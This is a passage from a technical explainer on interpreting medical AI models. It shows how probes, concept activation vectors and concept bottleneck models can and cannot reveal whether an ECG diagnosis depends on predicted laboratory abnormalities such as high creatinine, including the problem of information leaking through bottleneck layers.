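The simpler of the two is to predict the abnormality from the diagnosis score alone and compare the AUROC with that of the laboratory head. Suppose the laboratory head predicts high creatinine with an AUROC of 0.75. If the heart-failure score alone gives 0.74, the predicted abnormality mostly repeats the diagnosis and adds little as a reason for it. If the score alone gives 0.5, the two outputs are largely unrelated across patients, and a clinician would have little basis for treating one as the reason for the other.

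Researchers should use one diagnosis score at a time. The full set of the ECG model's scores would probably predict creatinine well simply because it includes a score for chronic kidney disease. Fedzechkina and colleagues found a related effect in models that answer questions about images. When the researchers asked a model whether an image contained a particular object, probes on the model's internal embeddings could recover almost everything about the scene, including objects not mentioned in the question. Probes on the scores for "yes" and "no" alone could recover mainly things that affected the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the image. With more output scores, probes could again recover details that were not part of the question.

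However, this check cannot prove dependence or rule it out. In the two-number example, the score 2·h₁ does not use h₂ but still predicts high creatinine with an AUROC of 0.78. A diagnosis head that computed 1.47·h₁ − 0.88·h₂ would use h₂, but its score would predict high creatinine no better than chance. A model could learn a similar formula if poor kidney function changed the ECG in a way that resembled an enlarged heart, because subtracting h₂ would correct for that change.

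The other check is to predict the abnormality from age and sex alone. If this works as well as the laboratory head, erasing the creatinine direction would also remove much of the information about age, so a fall in the heart-failure score could be an effect of age. In the X-ray study by Kim and colleagues, removing age caused the third-largest fall, 0.012.

Researchers can reduce confounding by age and sex by testing the laboratory head on patients of the same sex and similar age. If it can distinguish high from normal creatinine among women in their seventies, it is using information beyond age and sex. That would make the prediction more informative to a clinician, but it would not show that the diagnosis depends on the abnormality.

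### What the laboratory head does show

If a laboratory head predicts an abnormality well in new patients, its input embedding contains information associated with that abnormality. This is relevant to the diagnosis only if the laboratory head is a probe trained on the finished diagnostic model. The probe then uses the same embedding as the diagnosis head, and training it cannot add information about the abnormality to that embedding.

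Under those conditions, a probe's failure can be more informative than its success. If several probes trained on plenty of blood tests cannot distinguish patients with low magnesium from other patients, the diagnosis head is unlikely to rely on information about magnesium, and a hospital could stop showing "low magnesium" as a reason for any diagnosis. The head could still be using information too subtle for these probes to detect, so the researchers should include probes at least as complex as the head.

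Probes can also find information that should not influence a diagnosis. For example, if a probe had recovered the referring department from the X-ray networks that relied on department labels, researchers would have had a reason to investigate before they tried the networks elsewhere. Kim and colleagues suggest that hospitals start with the characteristics most strongly associated with the diagnosis among their own patients, because removing those usually had the largest effect. They advise each hospital to measure these associations itself, since they could not test whether the pattern held outside Boston.

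A laboratory head could also help a hospital monitor its model, because blood results usually arrive within hours, while discharge codes may take days or weeks. If the head's AUROC for creatinine fell soon after the hospital bought new ECG machines, that would be an early sign that the encoder was producing different embeddings. Staff would then have reason to check the diagnoses too, even if those did not depend on creatinine.

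## What do concept activation vectors add?

A laboratory head can show that an embedding contains information about creatinine, but not whether the diagnosis responds to that information. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) begins with the same kind of probe, then measures how the diagnosis responds to the concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for image classifiers, where it can test, for example, whether a "zebra" score depends on stripes. Researchers can test any concept they can collect examples of, even one not used in training, without altering the model.

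### From examples to a score

To test whether a heart-failure score responds to high creatinine, researchers would take these steps:

1. Collect ECGs from patients with high creatinine and from patients without it, and run the trained model on them to obtain each embedding h.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. It predicts high creatinine when v·h + b > 0, where v is a list of weights as long as the embedding and b is a constant.
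3. Scale v to length 1 and use it as the concept activation vector (CAV). The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in the space of embeddings, and v is its normal, the direction that points straight out of the surface towards high creatinine.
4. For each patient with heart failure, calculate how fast the heart-failure score D changes as the embedding moves along v:

   S(x) = lim(ε→0) [D(h + εv) − D(h)] / ε = ∇D(h)·v

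5. Find the share of these patients for whom the derivative is positive:

   TCAV = (heart-failure patients with S(x) > 0) / (all heart-failure patients)

6. Repeat the process with different comparison patients, typically 500 times, and test whether the TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5.

The first three steps train a probe on the finished diagnostic model, and the other three test whether the diagnosis score changes when the embedding moves in the probe's direction.

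A TCAV score near 1 means that moving towards high creatinine would raise the heart-failure score for almost every patient, while a TCAV score near 0 usually means the same move would lower it. A random direction is as likely to raise the heart-failure score as to lower it, so 0.5 is the natural baseline. TCAV counts only the sign of each derivative, so a derivative of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10.

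Kim and colleagues used a t-test in the last step. *Concept-Based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model* (Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues, 2023) applied TCAV to recordings of brain activity and used a rank test instead, because the scores were clearly not normally distributed.

Kim and colleagues checked the method against a known answer by training four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with captions that were wrong at a different rate for each network. They then removed the captions to measure how much each network had relied on them, and the TCAV scores closely matched the result. By contrast, when 50 people used saliency maps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing.

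Isolating a concept was easier in that experiment than it would be in medicine. The researchers made their caption examples by shuffling all the pixels outside the caption, which removed the picture. Researchers can't similarly remove the effects of a patient's heart from a medical signal and keep only those of her kidneys.

Kim and colleagues also tested a network that grades diabetic eye disease. A type of aneurysm that doctors associate with moderate disease had a fairly high TCAV score for the mild grade. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, and the doctor they consulted said she would want the network to give these aneurysms less weight in mild disease.

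### A score of 1 for a model that ignores creatinine

In the two-number example, the diagnosis head computes 2·h₁ and ignores h₂, the measure of kidney function. Its gradient is (2, 0) for every patient. A CAV along h₂ is (0, 1), so the derivative is 2·0 + 0·1 = 0, which correctly shows that the diagnosis does not respond to h₂.

Researchers might instead build the CAV from class means, the average embeddings of patients with and without high creatinine. The direction between them is (0.6, 1), as in the erasure example, or about (0.51, 0.86) when scaled to length 1. The derivative is then about 1.03 for every patient, so the TCAV score is 1, the highest possible, although the model ignores h₂. The score is high because moving towards the average patient with high creatinine also makes the heart larger, and the model responds to heart size.

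Class-mean directions are a standard choice. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) gives the formula for an established variant, the pattern CAV, which reduces to the difference between the two class means when the concept is a yes-or-no label. The table compares four ways to build the CAV for the same model.

| How researchers build the CAV | CAV | Derivative | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
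| Linear classifier, unlimited data | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with a mild penalty on large weights | (0.08, 1.00) | 0.16 | 1 |
| Class means, heart-failure patients only | (0.24, 0.97) | 0.49 | 1 |
| Class means, all patients | (0.51, 0.86) | 1.03 | 1 |

The second row uses a classifier that minimises the average squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights. Researchers often add such a penalty to keep a classifier from fitting noise. The penalty spreads the weight over correlated numbers, so heart size gets a small weight here. Even a small weight can affect the TCAV score, because the score depends only on the derivative's sign, not its size.

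The third row follows the advice in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) to take all examples from the same class, so that the CAV does not mix the concept with the features that define the class. If heart failure is defined as h₁ above 0, following this advice halves the derivative. The TCAV score stays at 1 because heart size and creatinine are still correlated among the patients with heart failure.

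Even the correct result in the first row is fragile. A TCAV score of 0 there means "no response", but the score would also be 0 if high creatinine lowered the heart-failure score for everyone. With a limited number of patients, the CAV would also fall slightly to one side of (0, 1) or the other, so the TCAV score would be 1 or 0 by chance. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows more generally that using more examples makes the CAV steadily more stable, but TCAV scores can remain unstable if some cases have a true derivative of 0. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and Tiomoko, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth function, so that a tiny change in a derivative no longer flips its contribution to the score.

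The significance test handles this kind of chance variation well, since scores that jump between 0 and 1 average about 0.5 and the concept fails the test. It does not protect against correlation, so it does not help with the class-mean CAV, whose score would be 1 in almost every repetition.

### Correlated concepts in real networks

Nicolson and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call a CAV entangled when it also separates examples of a different concept. A researcher who labels such a CAV "high creatinine" would unknowingly measure the effect of both concepts. The team reanalysed a use of CAVs in skin-cancer diagnosis and found that entanglement made some results impossible to interpret. The choice of comparison images also changed what a CAV meant. CAVs for the same concept can affect the output differently at different layers, so the team recommends testing several layers.

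The strongest recent evidence comes from *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026), which tested several methods on models whose true behaviour was known. Some simulated images included concepts that had no influence on the model but correlated with concepts that did. As that correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance a linear probe assigned to the irrelevant concepts increased 8- to 12-fold.

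They then trained a skin-cancer network on images without the outline of a microscope lens, so the network could not have learned to rely on that artefact. As they added the outline to more of the melanoma test images, the probe's score for it rose to as much as 12 per cent of the total importance. Two scores based on CAVs stayed high throughout.

Rane and colleagues propose ICON, a method that analyses all the concepts together. It divides the variation in a layer's activations among them and assigns any shared variation to the concept that contributes most. In the last two layers, it gave the unlearned artefact less than 1 per cent of the importance.

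ICON alone would not settle the creatinine question. It can correct only for concepts that researchers have labelled, so it could still attribute the effect of heart size to creatinine if nobody had measured heart size. It also measures what each layer contains rather than what the diagnosis head uses, so researchers would have to check whether creatinine still had a share at the diagnosis score.

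Even when a model uses a concept, the TCAV score describes only how the model would respond to a change in that concept. It does not show that the concept contributed to any particular patient's diagnosis. Suppose that a diagnosis head uses kidney function and computes h₁ + h₂. The derivative along h₂ is 1 for every patient, including one with healthy kidneys and an h₂ of −2. Her healthy kidneys lower her heart-failure score, but she still counts towards a TCAV score of 1 for high creatinine.

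### Testing ECG models for cardiologists' rules

Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, used TCAV to test whether ECG models rely on the rules that cardiologists apply. They trained a shallow network and a deeper one on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ECGs from 18,869 patients, and chose five concepts:

- a QRS complex lasting at least 120 milliseconds, a sign of left bundle branch block
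- a Sokolow-Lyon index above 3.5 millivolts, which adds wave sizes from two leads and suggests a thickened main pumping chamber
- abnormal Q waves, the first downward part of the QRS complex, which can indicate an earlier heart attack
- age over 75
- female sex

The researchers trained each network ten times from different random starting values and built ten CAVs for each copy, which gave 100 TCAV scores for every combination of layer, concept and diagnosis. They accepted a result only if the linear classifier was more than 70 per cent accurate, the middle half of the scores spanned less than 0.25, and that span did not include 0.5.

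Each of the three ECG rules consistently raised the score for its own diagnosis, in both networks and at every layer examined. A wide QRS complex and abnormal Q waves also lowered the score for a normal ECG. A high Sokolow-Lyon index did not consistently lower it, perhaps because many healthy people meet that rule. Age over 75 raised the scores for several diseases in some layers, and female sex raised the score for a normal ECG. Wagner and colleagues attribute the effect of sex at least partly to the difference between women and men in the share of normal ECGs in the data.

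The researchers conclude that the networks use the cardiologists' rules. The results fit that conclusion, but a correlation between a rule and its diagnosis could also produce them, because the three conditions guard only against chance. For each diagnosis, the researchers chose the rule that agreed with it most closely in their data, then compared patients who met the rule with randomly drawn patients who did not. The group with a wide QRS complex would therefore contain far more cases of left bundle branch block. A CAV that separates these groups could represent the block as a whole, including its characteristic shape in one lead. Moving along that CAV would then raise the block's score even if the network never measured width.

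A harder test would use patients whose QRS complex is wide for another reason, such as right bundle branch block. If moving the network's activations towards those of these patients still raised the score for left bundle branch block, the network would more likely be responding to width itself.

Other researchers have also taken their concepts from the ECG. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) represents each concept as a region of activation space instead of a single direction, and one of its tests uses four types of abnormal heartbeat as concepts.

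### Concepts that change over time

Hospital records add another difficulty, because a concept such as an infection develops over hours or days. Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020) extended TCAV to such records in *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*. They trained a network with the same design as DeepMind's kidney model on intensive care records from 47,296 adults to predict kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead.

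Concept activation vectors (CAVs) were used to measure three things separately. A concept is encoded if a linear classifier can recover it from the activations better than chance. It is present in a patient at a given time if the patient's activations are moving in the direction of the CAV. It influences the prediction if the prediction's derivative along the CAV is not 0. These distinctions help explain the case of the patient whose healthy kidneys lower her score, because the model could respond to high creatinine in general while her activations showed no sign of it.

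The first test of the method used artificial data with two concepts. Each concept altered a different five of the ten measurements and determined one of two labels. The derivatives for each label moved away from 0 only for the concept that determined that label. This is good evidence that the method works in a simple case, but the test did not show what happens when concepts alter some of the same measurements.

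The results from real patients were less clear:

| Concept | Could a classifier recover it? | Did it influence the predicted risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury itself, as a check | Yes | Yes |
| Painkillers that can harm the kidneys | Yes, but less well | Slightly |
| Antibiotics, as a sign of infection | Yes, AUROC 0.69 to 0.73 | Yes |
| Sex | No better than chance | Not tested |

For the painkillers, Mincu and colleagues compared patients who took them before a kidney injury with patients who had a kidney injury without taking them. Because both groups had kidney injuries, the CAV could not simply represent kidney injury. The researchers also matched patients in the two groups on age, sex, length of stay, time until the injury and whether they died in hospital. The small effect could mean that the model makes little use of these drugs, or that the CAV represents them poorly.

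The antibiotics result shows that a CAV can represent something other than the concept it is named after. In one patient, the activations aligned with the antibiotics CAV only some time after treatment began, closer to the kidney injury. The researchers conclude that their scores do not act as "feature detectors". The CAV had probably captured the course of illness that often accompanies antibiotics rather than the drugs themselves. A CAV for high creatinine could similarly respond to the general condition of patients with failing kidneys.

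Mincu and colleagues warn that confounding factors they did not match could produce a significant CAV, and that a researcher might keep adjusting the examples until an expected concept appears. When their classifier failed to recover sex, they did not conclude that the model ignores it, because the patients may have been too varied or the time window wrong.

### Potassium as the output

*ExECG* (Jang and Jo, 2026) comes closest to combining TCAV with the estimation of laboratory values from an ECG. The software applies several explanation methods to ECG models, and one demonstration uses a network trained to estimate potassium from the Boston recordings. Jang and Jo tested four concepts: an abnormal T wave, atrial fibrillation, a normal rhythm and a slow heart rate. The abnormal T wave had TCAV scores clearly above 0.5 across the layers, while the others stayed near 0.5.

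This reverses the roles in the model of Fernandes and colleagues, because here an ECG finding explains a predicted laboratory value. The practical advantage is that a cardiologist can check the tracing for an abnormal T wave, whereas checking "high creatinine" means waiting for a blood test.

The T-wave result fits the known effects of potassium on the ECG. But T waves can be abnormally tall or abnormally flat, and a concept that covers all abnormal T waves cannot show which change raises the estimate. Separate CAVs for tall and flattened waves would be more informative, and they should have opposite effects on the estimate if the network has learned the known pattern.

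Jang and Jo provide some evidence on this with a generated ECG, altered so that the network would predict a higher potassium level. The altered tracing had a more peaked T wave and a wider QRS complex, both recognised signs of high potassium. However, they give only this one example and do not report how accurately the network estimates potassium.

### Could laboratory abnormalities serve as concepts?

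Nobody appears to have published a TCAV analysis that uses laboratory abnormalities as the concepts and an ECG diagnosis as the output. Wagner and colleagues used ECG measurements, age and sex as concepts. Duan and colleagues compiled a long list of clinical concepts for their sparse autoencoder, but they drew it from machine-written ECG reports and the machine's measurements.

The missing analysis would need a trained diagnostic model with accessible embeddings and gradients, and ECGs paired with blood tests taken at about the same time. The Boston records contain such pairs. The comparison group should be patients who tested normal, because untested patients differ in other ways. Researchers would compute the derivatives on ECGs from another group of patients, who have the diagnosis in question.

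Many laboratory abnormalities might fail at the first step. Wagner and colleagues require a classifier to be at least 70 per cent accurate. Under the assumptions used earlier to convert AUROC into sensitivity and specificity, reaching that accuracy on two groups of equal size takes an AUROC of about 0.77. The laboratory head of Fernandes and colleagues would average about 65 per cent accuracy. In the Boston results of Liu and colleagues, high NT-proBNP would pass at about 76 per cent, and high creatinine would fall just short at about 67 per cent.

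Researchers would still have to account for correlation for any abnormality that passed. They could match the two groups on age, sex and an independent measure of the heart, such as its size on an ultrasound scan. In the two-number example, matching on heart size would remove the difference in h₁, and the class-mean CAV would give the correct derivative of 0.

Matching patients on the model's own heart-failure score instead would require no extra data. But with a linear diagnosis head, if two groups have the same average score, the difference between their mean activations is a direction that doesn't change the score. The score's derivative along the class-mean CAV would therefore be 0 whether or not the model used creatinine.

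## What changes when the diagnosis must pass through the clinical findings?

Concept activation vectors test whether a trained model responds to a finding, but correlated findings can make the result misleading. A concept bottleneck model is designed so that its output depends on predicted findings. One network, g, predicts named findings from the input, c = g(x), and another, f, computes the output from those predictions alone, y = f(c). The retinal referral system described earlier is similar but uses a detailed map instead of a list of findings.

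In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) showed how to turn an ordinary neural network into such a model. They resized one layer to hold one number per finding and trained each number to match its finding. In their medical example, they graded knee arthritis from 36,369 X-rays. The model first predicts ten findings that radiologists use for grading, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, then uses them to compute a grade from 0 to 3.

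### Correcting a finding

Suppose a bottleneck model for the woman in the emergency department uses two laboratory abnormalities. From her ECG it predicts a probability of 0.9 for high NT-proBNP (c₁) and 0.8 for high creatinine (c₂). It then computes the probability of heart failure as

p = σ(−3 + 3·c₁ + 1.5·c₂), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

The sum is −3 + 2.7 + 1.2 = 0.9, which gives a 71 per cent probability of heart failure. An hour later the laboratory reports that her creatinine is normal. Her doctor sets c₂ to 0, which lowers the sum to −0.3 and the probability to 43 per cent. If her NT-proBNP then comes back high, the doctor sets c₁ to 1 and the probability rises to 50 per cent.

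Koh and colleagues call this kind of correction an intervention. It isn't possible in a model with a side head, such as the laboratory head of Fernandes and colleagues. The doctor could change "high creatinine" to "normal" on the screen, but the diagnosis head would still compute 71 per cent from the same embedding. Koh and colleagues left models that predict concepts as an additional task out of their intervention experiments for this reason.

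Unlike a side head, the bottleneck also supports explanations such as "Without the predicted high creatinine, the probability would have been 43 per cent." This is a true statement about how this model works, but it does not mean that lowering the woman's creatinine would make heart failure less likely. Koh and colleagues give the example of a swollen knee, which could help a model predict arthritis even if causing the swelling would not cause the disease.

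In one experiment, correcting two of the ten knee findings reduced the typical error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The corrections used findings that radiologists had already recorded, so the experiment did not test whether doctors working with the model would notice its mistakes.

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee X-rays, where the typical error was 0.42 to 0.44, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. The bottleneck models were less accurate in a second task, identifying 200 species of bird from photographs, where they were wrong 20 to 24 per cent of the time and the ordinary network 17.5 per cent. A network that predicted the birds' features as a side task did best, at 16.2 per cent. Side heads can therefore be the better choice for a developer who wants accuracy and doesn't need to correct findings.

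### Independent, sequential and joint training

Koh and colleagues trained their bottleneck models in three ways:

- **Independent:** g learns to predict the findings, and f learns to compute the diagnosis from the true findings. The two networks meet only when the model is in use.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions.
- **Joint:** both learn together, by minimising the diagnosis loss plus λ times the loss for the findings. A small λ gives priority to the diagnosis.

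When the researchers replaced all ten predicted knee findings with the true ones, the independently trained model had the lowest error, because its second network had learned from true findings. Without corrections, it did slightly worse than the others, because its second network then received predictions that differed from its training data.

Joint training could leave the second network using the bottleneck values for something other than the findings they were named after, such as "bone spur". This evidently happened on the knee X-rays with λ at 0.01, where replacing the predicted findings with the true ones made the grades slightly worse.

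### How other information gets through

This problem is called leakage. The number meant to represent one finding also carries other information to the diagnosis. Suppose a wide QRS complex helps to predict heart failure, but the only finding in the bottleneck is high creatinine. Joint training could produce a creatinine probability of 0.95 for patients who have both high creatinine and a wide QRS complex, and 0.75 for patients with high creatinine alone. If the second network computes σ(−17 + 20·c), where c is the creatinine probability, the first group gets a heart-failure probability of 88 per cent and the second 12 per cent.

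The screen correctly shows "high creatinine" for both groups, but the difference between their diagnoses comes entirely from the QRS complex. Corrections also stop making sense. If a blood test confirms that a patient in the second group has high creatinine, the doctor sets c to 1, and her probability of heart failure jumps from 12 to 95 per cent, although the test only confirmed the model's prediction.

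Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found leakage in the knee model by reducing the bottleneck to one finding at a time. When the grade was predicted from the true value of one finding, the typical error was 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the finding. The jointly trained models, also limited to one finding, had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, nearly as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten. Predicting a finding cannot be more informative than knowing it, so the extra information must have leaked through the bottleneck.

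Sequential training does not use the grades to train g, and Margeloiu and colleagues found that the sequential models' errors were similar to those from the true findings. The errors were slightly lower for nine of the ten findings, however, which hints at some leakage. They concluded that independent training may be the only kind that provides the intended benefits of a bottleneck. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed clearly that sequential training can leak. They trained a network to predict whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using only images of other digits. The correct answers were always no, so they carried no information about whether a digit was odd or even. Yet a second network, trained on the first network's two probabilities, identified odd and even digits correctly 69 per cent of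 the time.

This is possible because a predicted probability carries more information than a yes-or-no answer. An image of a 9 usually gets a higher predicted probability of being a 4 than an image of a 0 does, because it looks more like a 4. Similarly, the predicted probability of low magnesium could depend on the general shape of the ECG, and a diagnosis network could use that information about shape even if magnesium had no bearing on the diagnosis.

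Leakage gets worse when the bottleneck omits an important finding. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments, the correct output depended on three independent findings, and the bottleneck contained only two of them. Predicting the output from the true values of those two gave an AUROC of 0.875, but a jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two numbers must also have carried information about the third. Adding a spare, unlabelled number for the missing information did not solve the problem, because that number did not reliably take up the third finding and sometimes carried information about the other two.

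In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trace these results to the training objective, which rewards each number for containing its finding but does not penalise it for containing other information. A number could even encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective.

### Closing the leak

One remedy is to give the second network only yes-or-no findings. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose findings were irrelevant to the output. Accuracy was high when the network received probabilities, but it fell to about 50 per cent with yes-or-no values, as it should when the findings are irrelevant.

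*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a more refined version of this remedy. The second network trains on true yes-or-no findings, and at prediction time the model averages its output over the possible combinations of findings, weighted by their probabilities. The woman in the emergency department has four possible combinations of NT-proBNP and creatinine. The probability that both are high is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and in that case the formula gives 82 per cent for heart failure. Averaging over all four combinations gives 69 per cent, close to the earlier 71. But the second network never trains on predicted probabilities, so it cannot learn to extract a hidden QRS width from them.

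Models that must base the diagnosis on predicted clinical findings are usually less accurate. Havasi and colleagues give two reasons: some relevant findings are missing, and the models don't represent how findings depend on each other. To address the second, they predict the findings in sequence, so that each prediction takes the earlier ones into account. If the findings were laboratory abnormalities, a high predicted creatinine could raise the predicted probability of high urea nitrogen, since failing kidneys tend to raise both.

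Yes-or-no findings may still not fully solve the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount of information about handwritten digits, which is a reason for caution with a bottleneck of 137 laboratory abnormalities, the number in the Oldenburg group's model.

Almudévar and colleagues instead add a penalty to the training objective. For a yes-or-no finding, the penalty pulls the number in the bottleneck towards 3 if the finding is present and −3 if it is absent. Patients with high creatinine would then all have nearly the same number, so that number could carry little information about the QRS complex. The fixed values also make corrections better defined. In Koh and colleagues' bird model, a correction meant setting the number to its 5th or 95th percentile in the training data, a rather arbitrary choice.

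For laboratory abnormalities, the penalty would also remove some useful information. Patients with creatinine levels of 1.4 and 8 would have nearly the same concept value. The method allows the creatinine level itself to be used as the concept, which would avoid this.

Researchers can also test a finished model for leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that a model can predict the findings accurately and still have leakage. Its test starts with the findings whose true values are least correlated with the output. One simple classifier predicts the output from those true values, and another predicts it from the model's predicted values for the same findings. If measured magnesium is almost useless for identifying heart failure but predicted magnesium identifies it well, the predicted value contains information other than the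 magnesium level.

The findings shown to clinicians may not be the ones in the bottleneck, so this should be checked before any of these tests. *ShifaMind* (2026) describes a bottleneck model for assigning diagnosis codes. The model computes its diagnoses from a long list of numbers built from concept-specific evidence. A separate head produces one score per concept for clinicians to inspect, but the diagnosis does not depend on that head, as is also the case in the ECG model of Fernandes and colleagues.

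### Heart volumes of less than a teaspoon

A number in the bottleneck can also contain too little of what its name promises. Han and Kim (2026), in *Loss Invariance Determines What Concept Layers Encode*, built a bottleneck model that estimates ejection fraction from ultrasound videos of the heart. Ejection fraction is the share of blood that the main pumping chamber ejects with each beat. The model predicts the chamber's volume when it is fullest (end-diastolic) and emptiest (end-systolic), and then applies the definition:

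ejection fraction = 100 × (end-diastolic volume − end-systolic volume) / end-diastolic volume

The two volumes determine the ejection fraction exactly, and the formula has no other input. Unlike the second network of an ordinary bottleneck model, the formula cannot learn to decode hidden information.

Han and Kim first trained the model on ejection fraction alone. On 1,276 test videos, its estimates were off by 6.89 percentage points on average, about as good as the 7.13 of a network that predicted ejection fraction directly. But its predicted volumes were useless. The reference end-diastolic volumes averaged 92 millilitres with a standard deviation of 45.7, and the reference end-systolic volumes averaged 44 with a standard deviation of 35.7. The predicted volumes had standard deviations of 0.1 millilitres, and every predicted end-diastolic volume was between 1.6 and 2.0 millilitres.

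This can happen because ejection fraction is a ratio, so it stays the same when both volumes change by the same factor. A heart that fills to 120 millilitres and empties to 60 has an ejection fraction of 50 per cent, and so does one that fills to 1.8 and empties to 0.9. Both pairs give the same loss, so training doesn't favour the real volumes.

The factor can differ from patient to patient, which probably explains why the spread almost disappeared. The model predicted end-systolic volumes from 0.6 to 1.4 millilitres. With the full volume fixed at about 1.8 millilitres, the lowest of these gives an ejection fraction of 67 per cent and the highest gives 22 per cent. The model seems to have kept the full volume nearly constant and used the end-systolic volume to encode ejection fraction. This would also account for the correlation of 0.63 between predicted and true end-systolic volumes, because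 hearts that eject little blood tend to have a lot left.

Han and Kim then added a second loss for the error of each volume in millilitres:

| | Trained on ejection fraction only | Trained on volumes as well |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, ejection fraction (percentage points) | 6.89 | 7.30 |
| Average error, end-systolic volume (mL) | 43.0 | 16.0 |
| Average error, end-diastolic volume (mL) | 89.8 | 25.8 |
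| Spread of end-systolic volumes (reference 35.7 mL) | 0.1 | 19.6 |
| Spread of end-diastolic volumes (reference 45.7 mL) | 0.1 | 22.5 |

The volumes became meaningful, though their spread was still only about half what it should have been. Han and Kim suspect that resizing every video to the same grid removes information about the heart's real size, but they did not test this. The drop in performance of 0.4 percentage points is small and somewhat uncertain, since two runs of the same model could differ by 0.13 points. Han and Kim used data from one hospital and trained each version only two or three times.

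An earlier version of their model shows how easy the problem is to miss. It had an extra loss for the ratio of the two volumes, and the error in that ratio was low throughout training. But the ratio is 1 minus the ejection fraction, so the extra loss repeated the first one and did nothing to fix the scale.

The same problem could arise with laboratory findings when an output depends on a ratio. For example, KDIGO criteria stage kidney injury partly by the ratio of creatinine to the patient's usual level. A bottleneck trained only on that ratio could predict 0.03 and 0.01 instead of 3.0 and 1.0, because both pairs give the same result. Jonkers and colleagues avoided this by training their forecasts on measured creatinine.

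### Naming parts of an ECG embedding

Koh and colleagues' method needs labels for every finding. *TRACE* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement in an ECG model by naming groups of numbers in the embedding. Sixteen numbers represent perfusion (the heart's blood supply), eight represent the heart's structure and eight represent its electrical conduction. Four of the five diagnosis heads each use only the group that textbook cardiology links to their diagnosis. The heads for heart attack and for changes in the ST segment or T wave use perfusion, the head for thickened heart muscle uses structure, and the head for conduction faults uses conduction. The fifth head, for normal ECGs, uses the whole embedding.

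Jia and colleagues tested this arrangement with probes and erasure. On PTB-XL, a probe on the perfusion group detected ST and T-wave changes with an AUROC of 0.953. But a probe on the conduction group also detected them, with an AUROC of 0.868, and the result was similar when patients with and without conduction faults were analysed separately. The conduction group therefore contains a good deal of information about things other than conduction.

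When the researchers set the perfusion group to zero, the AUROCs for heart attack and for ST and T-wave changes fell to 0.5, while the AUROC for conduction faults stayed at 0.916. They acknowledge that the design guarantees this result, because the conduction head never receives the perfusion numbers. Zeroing the group therefore confirms which inputs each head receives, but it cannot show that the perfusion group represents blood supply.

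In another experiment, Jia and colleagues divided the embedding into four named blocks of eight numbers and retrained the model with the blocks assigned to different diagnoses. In one assignment, for example, the heart-attack head read the block named "structure". All four assignments, including the one from cardiology, had AUCs within 0.0034 of each other. The cardiological assignment was consistently ahead, but only by 0.0026 on average. We should expect such small differences if the names have no effect, because the blocks are interchangeable before training, and training fits each block to the head that reads it. The model's accuracy therefore cannot show that the blocks represent what their names say, and Jia and colleagues conclude that the naming contributes little to prediction.

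The model also rebuilds the ECG through two pathways, named after the activation of the heart muscle (the QRS complex) and its recovery (the ST segment and T wave). A test that switched off each pathway did not support these names. Switching off the activation pathway should mainly have changed the QRS complex, but it had no clear effect on either part of the tracing. Switching off the recovery pathway changed the energy of both parts by 7 to 8 per cent.

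According to Jia and colleagues, the benefit of their design is that errors can be traced to a named pathway. We can be certain which numbers a wrong diagnosis came from, but a clinician who reads "from the perfusion pathway" may reasonably take the phrase to mean more than that.

### Could blood results be the bottleneck for an ECG?

A bottleneck of laboratory abnormalities would have two advantages. Hospitals already collect the labels, whereas Koh and colleagues needed radiologists to record findings for each X-ray. Staff could also make corrections during normal care by replacing each predicted abnormality with the real result when it arrived. But nobody appears to have published such a model for ECG diagnoses, and there are good reasons why it would work badly.

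The main problem with a laboratory bottleneck is that blood tests leave out rhythm and conduction, which an ECG shows best. Doctors diagnose atrial fibrillation from the irregular rhythm on the tracing, and no blood test can replace it. NT-proBNP is often high in these patients, but also in many others. If the bottleneck passed on only yes-or-no laboratory findings, it would discard the evidence that makes the diagnosis easy. If it passed on probabilities, joint training would strongly reward encoding the rhythm in them, and the probability of "low magnesium" might become a code for atrial fibrillation.

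If staff replaced every predicted abnormality with a real test result, the model would compute the diagnosis from blood tests alone, and the ECG would no longer influence it.

The bottleneck would suit diagnoses that doctors base on blood tests, such as anaemia or chronic kidney disease. There, however, the finding nearly restates the diagnosis. Havasi and colleagues offer a way to measure where a diagnosis lies between these extremes. Their completeness score is

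C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

where I(y; c) is the information that the findings c give about the diagnosis y, and I(y; c, x) is the information that the findings and the input x give together. For blood tests and an ECG, C should be close to 1 for anaemia and close to 0 for atrial fibrillation. Heart failure probably lies somewhere between.

Incomplete blood results would also make independent training harder in practice, because it needs the true value of every finding for each patient. Only about 12 per cent of the Boston patients that Liu and colleagues studied had an NT-proBNP result.

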